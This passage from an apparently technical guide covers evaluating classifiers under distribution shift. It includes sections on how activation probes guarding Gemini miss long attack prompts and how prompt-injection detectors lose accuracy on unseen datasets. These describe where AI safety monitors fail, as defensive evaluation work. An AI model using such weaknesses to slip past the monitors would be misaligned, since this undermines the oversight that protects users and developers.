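The attention probe had a combined test error of only 3.5%, even though it missed seven out of eight long attacks. The combined error is a weighted average of nine error rates, four for false alarms and five for missed attacks. The false-alarm rates for short and long ordinary prompts each have a weight of 50, while those for harmless security questions have a weight of 2. The paper's formula gives each missed-attack rate a weight of 5, but the published totals fit a weight of 2.

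Those weights add up to 114, of which long attacks account for 2, or under 2%. Missing every long attack would add only 1.8 points to a probe's combined error, while flagging every long harmless prompt would add 44. The attention probe's combined error was 3.5%, with 1.5 points coming from missed long attacks. It therefore ranked ahead of a probe with a combined error of 5.4% that missed just 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. With the weights in the printed formula, the attention probe's combined error would have been about 7.3%, which still poorly reflects its performance on long prompts.

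False alarms deserve heavy weight because attacks are rare, so even a low false-positive rate would block far more harmless prompts than attacks. Other companies make a different trade-off. Anthropic describes a deliberate "safety margin" in the cyber-misuse classifiers guarding its Claude Fable 5 model. The classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and Anthropic made the margin larger than for its earlier models.

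A single total, however it is weighted, can't show whether a detector works on a particular kind of prompt. The failure is visible here because Kramár and colleagues also published all nine rates separately.

### Taking the maximum

An alternative is to use the highest token score instead of the average. In the example above, the maximum is +10 however long the prompt is. But each extra token in a harmless prompt is another chance for a high score by accident. If this happens to two harmless tokens in a million, independently of one another, about 0.2% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would contain such a token, compared with 83% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

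One design in the study used 20 sets of weights, took the highest token score under each, and added the 20 maxima. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Its false-positive rate on short ordinary prompts was 1.1%, so a test on short prompts would have given little sign of this problem.

The 82% partly reflects how the researchers chose the threshold and the training run. When they gave missed attacks less weight in that choice, the same design flagged 23% of long harmless prompts. That rate would still make it unusable for people who work with large codebases.

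### Windows or longer training prompts

For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that is a compromise between the average and the maximum. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. In the worked example, a window inside the attack averages +10 at any prompt length. A harmless token scoring +5 among nine that score −1 gives a plain average of −0.4, so it would not set off a false alarm by itself.

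The other fix was to train an ordinary attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones. The table compares these probes with the earlier ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers gave written instructions to judge each prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
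| Average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.1 |
| Sliding windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The attention probe trained on long prompts had the lowest combined error of any probe, so the design could handle long prompts when trained on them. But this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The window probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts. The difference between missing 3.0% and 1.3% of attacks is about four attacks out of 231, too few to say that one method is better.

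A probe is tiny, and a company that screens millions of prompts could probably afford the extra training cost. The cost is a bigger obstacle for researchers who want to compare many designs. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. It was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep, so its success is weaker evidence that training on short prompts is enough.

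The plain attention probe ranked documents at least as well as the window probe on public datasets where the training and test texts came from the same source. Fixing the problem with length also did little for other differences between training and use. For example, the training set contained only 41 attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, and the window probe missed 26% of such attacks in the test.

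### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A company can combine a cheap probe with a language model that costs more to run. Kramár and colleagues did this using two thresholds, as the State Department did with its cables, but sent the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of a person.

The combined error was lowest when the probe passed about 8% of prompts on to Flash (an appendix gives 3%), and was then lower than either classifier's error alone. Passing on more prompts than that made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

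The averaging probe would be a poor first step, because its scores don't identify long attacks as uncertain. In the worked example, it gives the long attack −0.9998 and a long harmless prompt −1. Any range of scores that sent the attack to Flash would therefore also send nearly every long harmless prompt, and those prompts cost the most to run through a language model. The probe has to handle long prompts well for the second step to be useful.

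The second model also has to handle long prompts. Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.4%. A company that chose Flash-Lite to save money would miss most of the long attacks that the probe passed on.

### Later results

Newer models have superseded those in the study. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google's developer service has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to later models since 1 December 2026, and Google has released several versions of Gemini 4. The prompted models' error rates are therefore out of date, and so are the probes' exact rates, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Google would need to train new probes for Gemini 4. The arithmetic of averages and maxima applies to any model. Google DeepMind says its findings informed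 the probes it deployed on Gemini, but it does not appear to have published the same test on a newer version.

Later studies of other classifiers found similar effects at much shorter lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in language models' answers. On one model, the maximum beat the average by 8 points of AUC when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12 points when the limit was 1,024. The value of attention is less clear. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe did consistently worse than a plain average at detecting unsafe answers, and in one test the gap was largest on long answers. The researchers suggest this is because an attention probe also has to learn which tokens matter, which is hard with few unsafe examples.

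The DeepMind test could not fully separate length from content, because the long prompts were also full of code. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effect of dilution by harmless text from that of length, using safety classifiers that work from the text itself. They placed short unsafe texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and increased the total from about 250 words to about 32,000. Average recall across 13 classifiers fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the space by repeating the unsafe text, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, and a smaller part from length itself. Results varied widely between classifiers. At the longest setting, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of the unsafe texts, while WildGuard caught almost none, down from 86% at the shortest.

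Chen and colleagues recovered much of the loss by cutting each text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, checking each chunk, and flagging the whole text if any chunk looked unsafe. This raised the average F1 of six classifiers at 32,000 words from 40% to 79%. The test favored this method, because the researchers had already removed any Wikipedia passage that a group of safety classifiers flagged. Chunking also helped when the surrounding text was code, real conversations or Chinese, though it helped less with code than with conversations.

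Chunking takes the maximum score across chunks, so false alarms become more likely with length here too. A text of 32,000 words makes about 64 chunks of 512 words, and a prompt of a million tokens makes roughly 1,500. If false alarms on different chunks were independent, limiting them to 1% of harmless million-token prompts would require a false-positive rate of about one in 150,000 per chunk.

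## What can be learned about a new source without labelling it

Google DeepMind could count the attacks its probes missed because it knew which test prompts were attacks. People who reuse a classifier often have thousands of new documents and no labels. They can still compare the new documents with the old ones, examine the classifier's scores, or check whether several classifiers agree. Each method relies on an assumption that they can't confirm from the unlabelled documents.

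### Two worlds with the same documents

Suppose an electricity company's complaint classifier flags every message that contains an angry word. The company has tested it on 10,000 labelled letters and now runs it on 10,000 unlabelled chat messages. The table shows the letters and two possibilities for the chat messages.

| | Old letters | Chat, world A | Chat, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
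| Flagged, truly complaints | 4,500 | 2,700 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Not flagged, truly complaints | 500 | 800 | 100 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

In World A, a covariate shift, three-quarters of angry messages and one in eight calm ones are complaints, the same rates as among the letters. In World B, a label shift, complaints have fallen from half of the letters to a tenth of the new messages, but 90% of complaints and 30% of other messages are still angry. Both worlds are consistent with the old labels.

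The messages and their scores are identical in the two worlds, so any calculation on them gives the same result in both. An estimate of 83% accuracy would be right in world A and 11 points too high in world B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 77.5%, would be 5.5 points off in either world. Collecting a million more messages would only make the estimate of the flagged share more precise.

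*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled old documents and unlabelled new ones determine the accuracy on the new source only if some assumption about the shift leaves exactly one possible p(y|x) for that source. Assuming label shift is enough, and so is assuming covariate shift if the new source has no kinds of document that were missing from the old one. Knowing only that the shift is one or the other, as the company does here, is not enough. If the meaning of "complaint" may have changed too, any accuracy from 0 to 100% is possible.

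If the company knew the prevalence of complaints, for example that they made up 10% of the chat messages, it could rule out world A. But prevalence is no easier to find. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that estimating prevalence, calibrating scores and predicting accuracy under shift are equivalent problems, in the sense that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two.

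*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels for each document. For every category, the set must include the right label at least, say, 90% of the time. A classifier could meet this standard by always returning every label, but the result would be useless. Han and colleagues construct two scenarios with the same labels from the old source and the same documents from the new one. They prove that any rule that meets the standard in both scenarios without new labels must return needlessly large sets in one of them.

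### A limit on the new error

There is a well-known upper limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any yes-or-no classifier h,

error on the new source ≤ error on the old source + ½d + λ

The distance d measures how different the two sources are, as far as classifiers of the same type as h can detect. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of the old documents and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new documents that a single classifier of this type could achieve.

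To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest total error on old and new documents, λ. Whenever h is wrong about a new document, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So the error of h on new documents is at most the error of h* on them plus the rate at which the two disagree on them. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on old documents. They can disagree on an old document only if one of them is wrong, so their old disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors on old documents. The error of h on new documents is therefore at most its error on old documents plus ½d plus λ.

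Researchers can estimate the distance d without labels by training a classifier to distinguish old documents from new ones. The better the classifier does, the greater the distance. With a limited sample, the bound needs an extra term to allow for chance, which shrinks as the sample grows. But λ includes an error rate on the new source, so calculating it requires labels from that source.

In the complaints example, both worlds have an old error of 0.20 and a ½d of 0.24, which is the fall in the share of angry messages from 60% to 36%. Only λ differs between them. If we consider only classifiers that look for an angry word, λ is 0.37 in world A and 0.48 in world B. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 0.81 in world A and 0.92 in world B, while the true errors are 0.17 and 0.28. The bound holds in both worlds but is far too loose to help the company decide anything.

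The bound is more useful for showing what a user has to assume. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and adapted for a new user. This should work if users generally agree on what counts as spam, because one classifier could then work well for all of them and λ could be small. Measurements of their unlabelled email cannot show whether they agree.

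### Testing whether the documents differ

It is easier to find out whether the documents have changed at all. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early comparison of methods for this. It covers images and leaves text for later research, but the same steps apply to text. First, a program reduces each document to a few numbers. A statistical test then compares these numbers for the old and new documents and flags a change if the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

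The classifier's own scores for each category worked best overall. For each category, the test finds the score at which the share of old documents below it differs most from the share of new ones. With ten categories there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the test divides the usual 5% significance level by ten, which requires stronger evidence from each category.

The researchers altered sets of images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing images of one category. The table shows how often this test detected the change.

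| New images examined | All kinds of change | Changes to a tenth of the data | Images of one category removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 25% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 66% | 70% |

As the last column shows, with small samples the test usually missed a change in how common a category was. When positives are rare, such a change can be enough to ruin precision. The test can also miss a change that affects only a few documents, and it can't detect a pure concept shift however many documents it examines.

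The test also often raises an alarm about real changes that do no harm. In one experiment, the classifier was trained to recognise 100 objects from photographs taken from one range of angles, then given photographs taken from the opposite side. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The test also raised an alarm about the standard split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. With enough documents, almost any two sources will differ detectably, so a user with a million new documents should expect an alarm whatever the classifier's accuracy.

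Rabanser and colleagues could tell harmful changes from harmless ones only by looking up the true labels of the images that most clearly belonged to the new source.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach estimates accuracy directly from the classifier's confidence. The simplest version averages the confidence over the new documents. If a calibrated classifier averages 83%, the estimate is that 83% of its answers are right.

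In the complaints example, a classifier calibrated on the old letters would be 75% confident on angry messages and 87.5% confident on calm ones. Its average confidence on the chat messages would be 83%, which equals its accuracy in world A but is 11 points too high in world B. The method assumes that a given score means the same thing in both sources.

A classifier's average confidence on a new source can be far higher than its accuracy. Shen and colleagues tested a machine-text detector on unseen domains, where its average confidence was at least 94%. But it confidently labelled so many human texts as machine-written that its accuracy can't have been above 70%.

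Garg and colleagues proposed a less demanding method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled old documents wrong. ATC picks a confidence cut-off that exactly 100 of those documents fall below, say 0.72. If 230 of 1,000 new documents fall below 0.72, the estimated error is 23%. The documents below the cut-off don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong, but their number has to match the number of errors on the new source too.

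The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The researchers first calibrated every classifier on old data. The estimates in the third column use the rate at which two models trained on the same data disagree as the error rate.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
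| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Non-living objects, kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three methods on every row. Its estimate for the Amazon reviews was accurate enough to be useful, but its estimate for online comments was typically seven points out. An error that large could easily hide the loss of about four to six points that text classifiers trained on tobacco papers suffered on modern office documents. All three methods did badly on the last row, which tests categories that contain new kinds of object, roughly as a "letter" category might come to include emails.

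Garg and colleagues also examined a simple artificial case in which a classifier relies on both a genuine cue and a shortcut. ATC still estimated accuracy correctly when the shortcut stopped working in the new source, but it overestimated accuracy when the genuine cue became weaker and every document was closer to the borderline.

Confidence can also fall when accuracy doesn't, which causes a false alarm. The textbook's film-review classifier, for example, has few words to count in a very short review, so it can give a score close to 0.5 even when its answer is right. Moving that classifier from long reviews to short ones could lower its estimated accuracy much more than its true accuracy.

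Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) turn such estimates into a decision in *Suitability Filter*. They train a second, small model on labelled old documents to predict from several measures of confidence whether each of the classifier's answers is right. They then average its predictions separately over the old test set and the new documents. The user chooses the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, say five points. If a statistical test rules out a larger drop, the result is "suitable"; otherwise it is "inconclusive".

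This burden of proof is sensible because the suitability filter returns "inconclusive" when it has too few documents. An ordinary test for shift would raise no alarm, which a user could mistake for good news. In tests on satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than three points. Pouget and colleagues also tested it on online comments and images of cells.

The filter makes a dangerous mistake when it returns "suitable" for a source on which the classifier has become less accurate. In the complaints example, the second model would learn from the letters that 75% of flags and 87.5% of non-flags are right. It would then estimate an accuracy of 83% on the chat messages, up from 80% on the letters. With enough messages, the filter would return "suitable" even in world B, where accuracy has dropped by eight points. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure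 the second model is calibrated for the new source without assumptions about how the sources differ. If the new source is a subgroup of the old one, they suggest calibrating the model separately for many subgroups in advance. In other cases, they recommend regular quality checks and an adjusted margin.

Text adds a difficulty because people often disagree about the right label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, studied the usual calibration method, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Developers choose that number using a single label per document, usually the majority's. For many pairs of sentences, Dogah compared the calibrated confidence with the opinions of 100 people per pair on whether one sentence followed from the other. The classifiers were still too confident. Matching the spread of human opinion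 required a divisor at least twice as large, compared with about 1.3 times as large for photographs of objects.

The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for its ambiguity, so the problem is probably smaller on ordinary text. But readers often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so a classifier's confidence may be 90% even when a third of readers would choose the other label.

### Watching for disagreement between models

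If two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Researchers have used this to look for errors without labels. They take several classifiers that all do well on the old documents and check whether the classifiers disagree more on the new ones.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a recent version called D3M. It works in three stages:

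1. The developers train a neural network whose final layer has a range of plausible scores for each document instead of one fixed set. Sampling from that range produces many slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. They draw batches of old documents and measure how often each version's answers differ from the main classifier's. They record the highest rate for each batch, which gives a normal range.
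3. They do the same with a batch of new documents, and D3M raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, 90% of those recorded earlier.

With that setting, about one batch in ten would cause a false alarm even if nothing had changed. D3M does not need the old documents after the second stage, which matters to a hospital that can't send patient records to every place it uses the model.

The table shows how often three methods raised an alarm when given 50 new cases from sources where the classifier did worse. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during use. The last column gives the results of a shift test on the classifier's scores, as in *Failing Loudly*.

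| New source | D3M | Detectron | Shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| A newer set of object photographs | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 99% | 96% | 87% |

With only ten cases, D3M caught 38%, 40% and 89%. Its results on the heart-disease records also varied widely between runs.

Such methods should raise fewer alarms about harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected it.

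False alarms can still happen when the alternative versions are wrong and the main classifier is right. The theory behind D3M suggests this is more likely with very flexible models. Versions of such a model can label every old document the same way and still differ on almost any other document, so nearly any shift looks harmful.

D3M can also miss real harm. Its guarantees assume that the correct label for a given document has not changed. If a regulator changes the definition of a complaint, the versions will keep giving the old answers and agree as much as before. Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M can also fail when the main classifier was poorly trained. The versions may then disagree so much on old documents that their disagreement on new ones doesn't stand out, and D3M detects the harm hardly more often than it raises false alarms. A more accurate classifier reduces this risk.

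Versions of one classifier may also share its mistakes. If they have all learned that the word "gay" indicates toxicity, they will agree on the wrong answer. This may be why accuracy estimates based on disagreement were off by 17 to 18 points on text in the tests by Garg and colleagues. The two models in those tests started from the same pre-trained language model and probably made many of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on images and tables of health data, so its performance on text is an open question.

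### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Someone with labelled documents from several old sources can train the classifier on all the sources but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. This requires no new labels, and each test measures the classifier's actual errors on a source it was not trained on.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will read, or attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Like the Gemini probes, these classifiers work from a language model's activations. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets for testing.

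A probe on the model Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. When each dataset was scored by a probe that had not been trained on it, the AUC was 0.912. This means a random harmless prompt outscored a random malicious one about 9% of the time, up from 0.4%. For probes on three other models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Some of the drop may occur because the lower figure pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ.

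Accuracy on individual datasets does not have that problem. Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allowed a comparison, though the two columns use different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset seen in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
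| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The losses ranged from 1 to 25 points, and the ordinary test did not predict which would be large. Results also depended on the language model. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the 17 test datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing which of these a prompt came from was enough to label it. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This does not fully explain the loss, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. A shift test would presumably flag almost all 17 datasets, including Safeguard, where the loss was only about a point.

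To look for shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations down into features that are each supposed to represent one concept, and recorded each feature's weight in the classifier. The next step was to leave out each dataset in turn and see how much of the weight remained:

retention = lowest weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.25, so its weight depended mostly on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Google's Gemma 3. These percentages depend on the cut-off, and range from 14% to 56% when it is moved to 0.3 or 0.7.

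Removing the 14 shortcut features found on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these 14 features caused the loss. Seven standard repairs also failed, including giving some prompts more weight and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst repair deleted the information most useful for identifying datasets. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, which suggests that the classifier needs some of this information to recognise attacks. Fomin did not try every setting, so a better-tuned repair might do more.

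Fomin works for Zenity, a security company that may benefit if customers stop trusting existing detectors, and the paper reports that the probe beats several rival products on some kinds of attack. But the main result lowers the score of Fomin's own classifiers, and the code and datasets are public, so others can check it.

Leaving out datasets estimates the typical loss of accuracy much more realistically than a random split does, but it can't guarantee how the classifier will do on the next source, because all the labels come from old ones. Even if the next source were drawn at random from the same pool as the 17 test datasets, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance that the classifier would do worse on it than on any of them, and the lowest accuracy among the 17 was 43%.

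A company's own traffic isn't a random draw from public datasets, so even those odds may be too optimistic. Fomin points out that the test will understate the loss if the datasets were all made in similar ways, and that attackers who adapt to the classifier can cause failures the test would never show. The result also depends on which data is left out. Verma's fake-news classifiers did well on later articles but badly on unfamiliar topics, so a developer who had left out only the later years would have missed the problem. And if a company defines a malicious prompt differently from the people who labelled the old datasets, the classifier could pass all 17 tests and still misclassify the company's prompts.

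## How to label a sample of the new documents and use the result

A company can have experts label a sample of its documents to check how well a classifier works on them. A few hundred labels are often enough to show whether most of the classifier's flags are correct. Showing that it misses few of the documents it should flag takes far more labels, and the experts' labels can be wrong.

### Defining the category again

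The people who will use the results should first write down what the category means for the new use, because the old classifier may have used the same name for something different. If the category is "complaint", they have to decide whether a polite refund request counts and how to label a message that praises the engineer but disputes the bill.

Mismatched definitions can look like a failure of the classifier. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a model that marks names, addresses and other personal details so that a program can remove them. An early version had an F1 score of 86.4% on development documents from three collections of medical and court texts. It scored 42.5% on 200 passages from 20 newer judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, although its training data included other cases from the same court. Both scores count a marked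 phrase as right only if its type and both its ends match the label exactly.

Graehl suspected that mismatched labels contributed more to the drop than the type of document or a shortage of training data, but did not test the three separately. Graehl had converted the older court labels from another scheme, while the labels on the newer judgments used the model's scheme directly.

The suspicion is plausible, because small differences in convention can lower scores a lot under exact matching. In another of Graehl's tests, a language model marked "Amara Bell" as one name where the reference labels had "Amara" and "Bell" separately. That model scored 78.0% on exact matches and 97.2% when Graehl counted characters instead. But convention probably doesn't explain everything, because on a more varied set of sentences the early privacy model scored only 76.6% even by characters, while a later version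 scored 91.6%.

Someone then has to turn the definition into written guidance, often called a codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote the codebook for one political-science task, adding clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same people labelled the same texts both times, so practice may account for some of the rise.

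Experts' time is expensive, so *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking a draft codebook against a list of common gaps before any expert sees it. It also helps to ask experts for a short reason with each label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, reports that agreement was still too low after annotators had trained for a semester. The labels were hard to assess because the researchers did not know what the annotators had focused on. The paper concludes that the guidance should have stated whether implied opinions counted.

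The final test should not include documents that were used to improve the guidance. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which compares ways of revising a codebook with limited expert time, kept 110 labelled sessions out of the revision process so they could be used for testing.

### How many documents to label

For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / e²

where a is the expected accuracy, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for a 95% interval. With an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 points, n is 385. The size of the source hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

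If 1% of the documents are positive, a sample of 385 contains about four positives. A classifier that found all four could still have a recall as low as 47%. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) recommends labelling between 250 and 1,250 random texts, and many more when under 1% are positive.

In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 585 of 10,000 documents, 90 of them correctly, and missed 10 positives among the other 9,415. Estimating precision requires few labels. If experts label 200 of the flagged documents and find 31 positives, the estimated precision is 15.5%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 21%.

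Recall is much harder to estimate. Suppose the experts also read the other flagged documents, so they know that 90 of all the flagged documents are right, and then check 300 unflagged documents and find no misses. If a share m of the unflagged documents were misses, the chance of drawing 300 without one would be (1 − m)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. So as far as the experts can tell, up to about 94 of the 9,415 unflagged documents could be misses, and recall could be as low as 90 / (90 + 94), or 49%, when it is actually 90%.

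To show that recall is at least 80%, the experts would have to check about 1,200 unflagged documents without finding a miss. If there are ten misses among all the unflagged documents, the chance of finding none in that sample is only about one in four.

Drawing the sample at random within bands of the classifier's score makes better use of the experts' time. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 1,000 unflagged documents with the highest scores. Checking 250 documents from that band would find two misses on average, while checking 250 from the whole unflagged pile would usually find none. Each labelled document represents four in the band, so two misses give an estimate of eight. Giving labelled documents from different bands equal weight would overstate how common misses are.

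The lowest band still needs checking. If experts label 50 of its remaining 8,415 documents, each labeled document represents about 168, and even if they find no misses, the band could contain nearly 500. Skipping it means trusting the classifier's low scores, and the averaging probe's low scores were unreliable on long prompts.

### Measuring how far experts agree

At least two experts should label each document, separately and without seeing the classifier's answer. An expert who knows that a confident model has flagged a document may go along with it, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. Mixing flagged and unflagged documents in one batch also keeps the experts from guessing the classifier's answer from the batch a document is in.

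The share of documents on which two experts agree can be misleading when positives are rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two experts disagree on 5% of documents. If half the documents are positive, random labels in the same proportions would disagree 50% of the time, so alpha is 0.90. If only 5% are positive, random labels would disagree 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 0.47. In the second case, the experts disagree about a large share of the documents that either of them calls positive.

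Nakamura and colleagues labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. For negative campaigning, pairs of coders agreed on 98.7% of texts, and alpha was 0.87. For commercial issues, in another study, they agreed on 90%, but alpha was only 0.37. For emotive rhetoric, they agreed on 53%, and alpha was slightly below zero. Labels as unreliable as those for emotive rhetoric would be almost useless for measuring a classifier's accuracy. When positives are rare and there are only 100 texts, changing one label can change alpha a lot, so it is worth looking at the disagreements before drawing conclusions from a single low value.

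### Correcting a count

Some users don't need the right answer for each document, only the number of positives. The flagged share p is a poor estimate of prevalence π, since p = rπ + f(1 − π), with r for recall and f for the false-positive rate as before. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, p is 5.85%, r is 90% and f is 5%, so the estimate is 0.85 / 85, or 1%, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on f. If the user put f at 4%, the estimate would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be below zero. A random sample of 385 documents measures f only to within about two points, so using the formula here would take far more labels.

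The two rates also have to be measured on documents from the new source. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they aren't. Two language models answered biology questions, and other models judged whether the answers were right. For one judge, r − f was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

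*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to put an interval around the estimate. The researchers used a classifier to find similar items in different reviewers' reports, and measured r on 70 positives (61 found) and 1 − f on 94 negatives (91 right). They then redrew the papers and the two rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results. This accounts for chance but assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs. The formula also cannot help when a classifier flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), because the batch could contain no positives or many that the classifier missed.

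Prediction-powered inference takes the flagged share of all documents and subtracts the classifier's average overcount in a random labelled sample, so it does not require separate estimates of r and f. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

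Combining the classifier's answers with the expert labels can still give a less precise count than using the labels alone. With 400 random labels in the 10,000-document example, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for the labels alone, because the false flags add noise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the classifier. The best weight in this example is only about 0.15, which reduces the margin to about 0.9 points. This classifier therefore makes the count only slightly more precise if the sample is drawn without regard to its answers.

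Design-based supervised learning (DSL), from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), allows some documents a higher chance of being labelled than others, so it suits a sample drawn in score bands. The steps are:

1. Give every document a known chance c of being labelled, never zero, and record it.
2. Have experts label the documents drawn.
3. Predict the expert's label for every document. The full method fits a new model for this, and never predicts a document with a model that learned from it. In the simplest version, the prediction g is the classifier's own answer, 1 or 0.
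4. Give each unlabelled document the value g, and each labelled one the value g + (y − g) / c, where y is the expert's label.
5. Add up the values, or use them in place of labels in a later analysis.

Suppose the experts label one in three of the 585 flagged documents and one in 35 of the rest, 464 in all.

| Documents | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not labelled | 390 | 1 | 390 |
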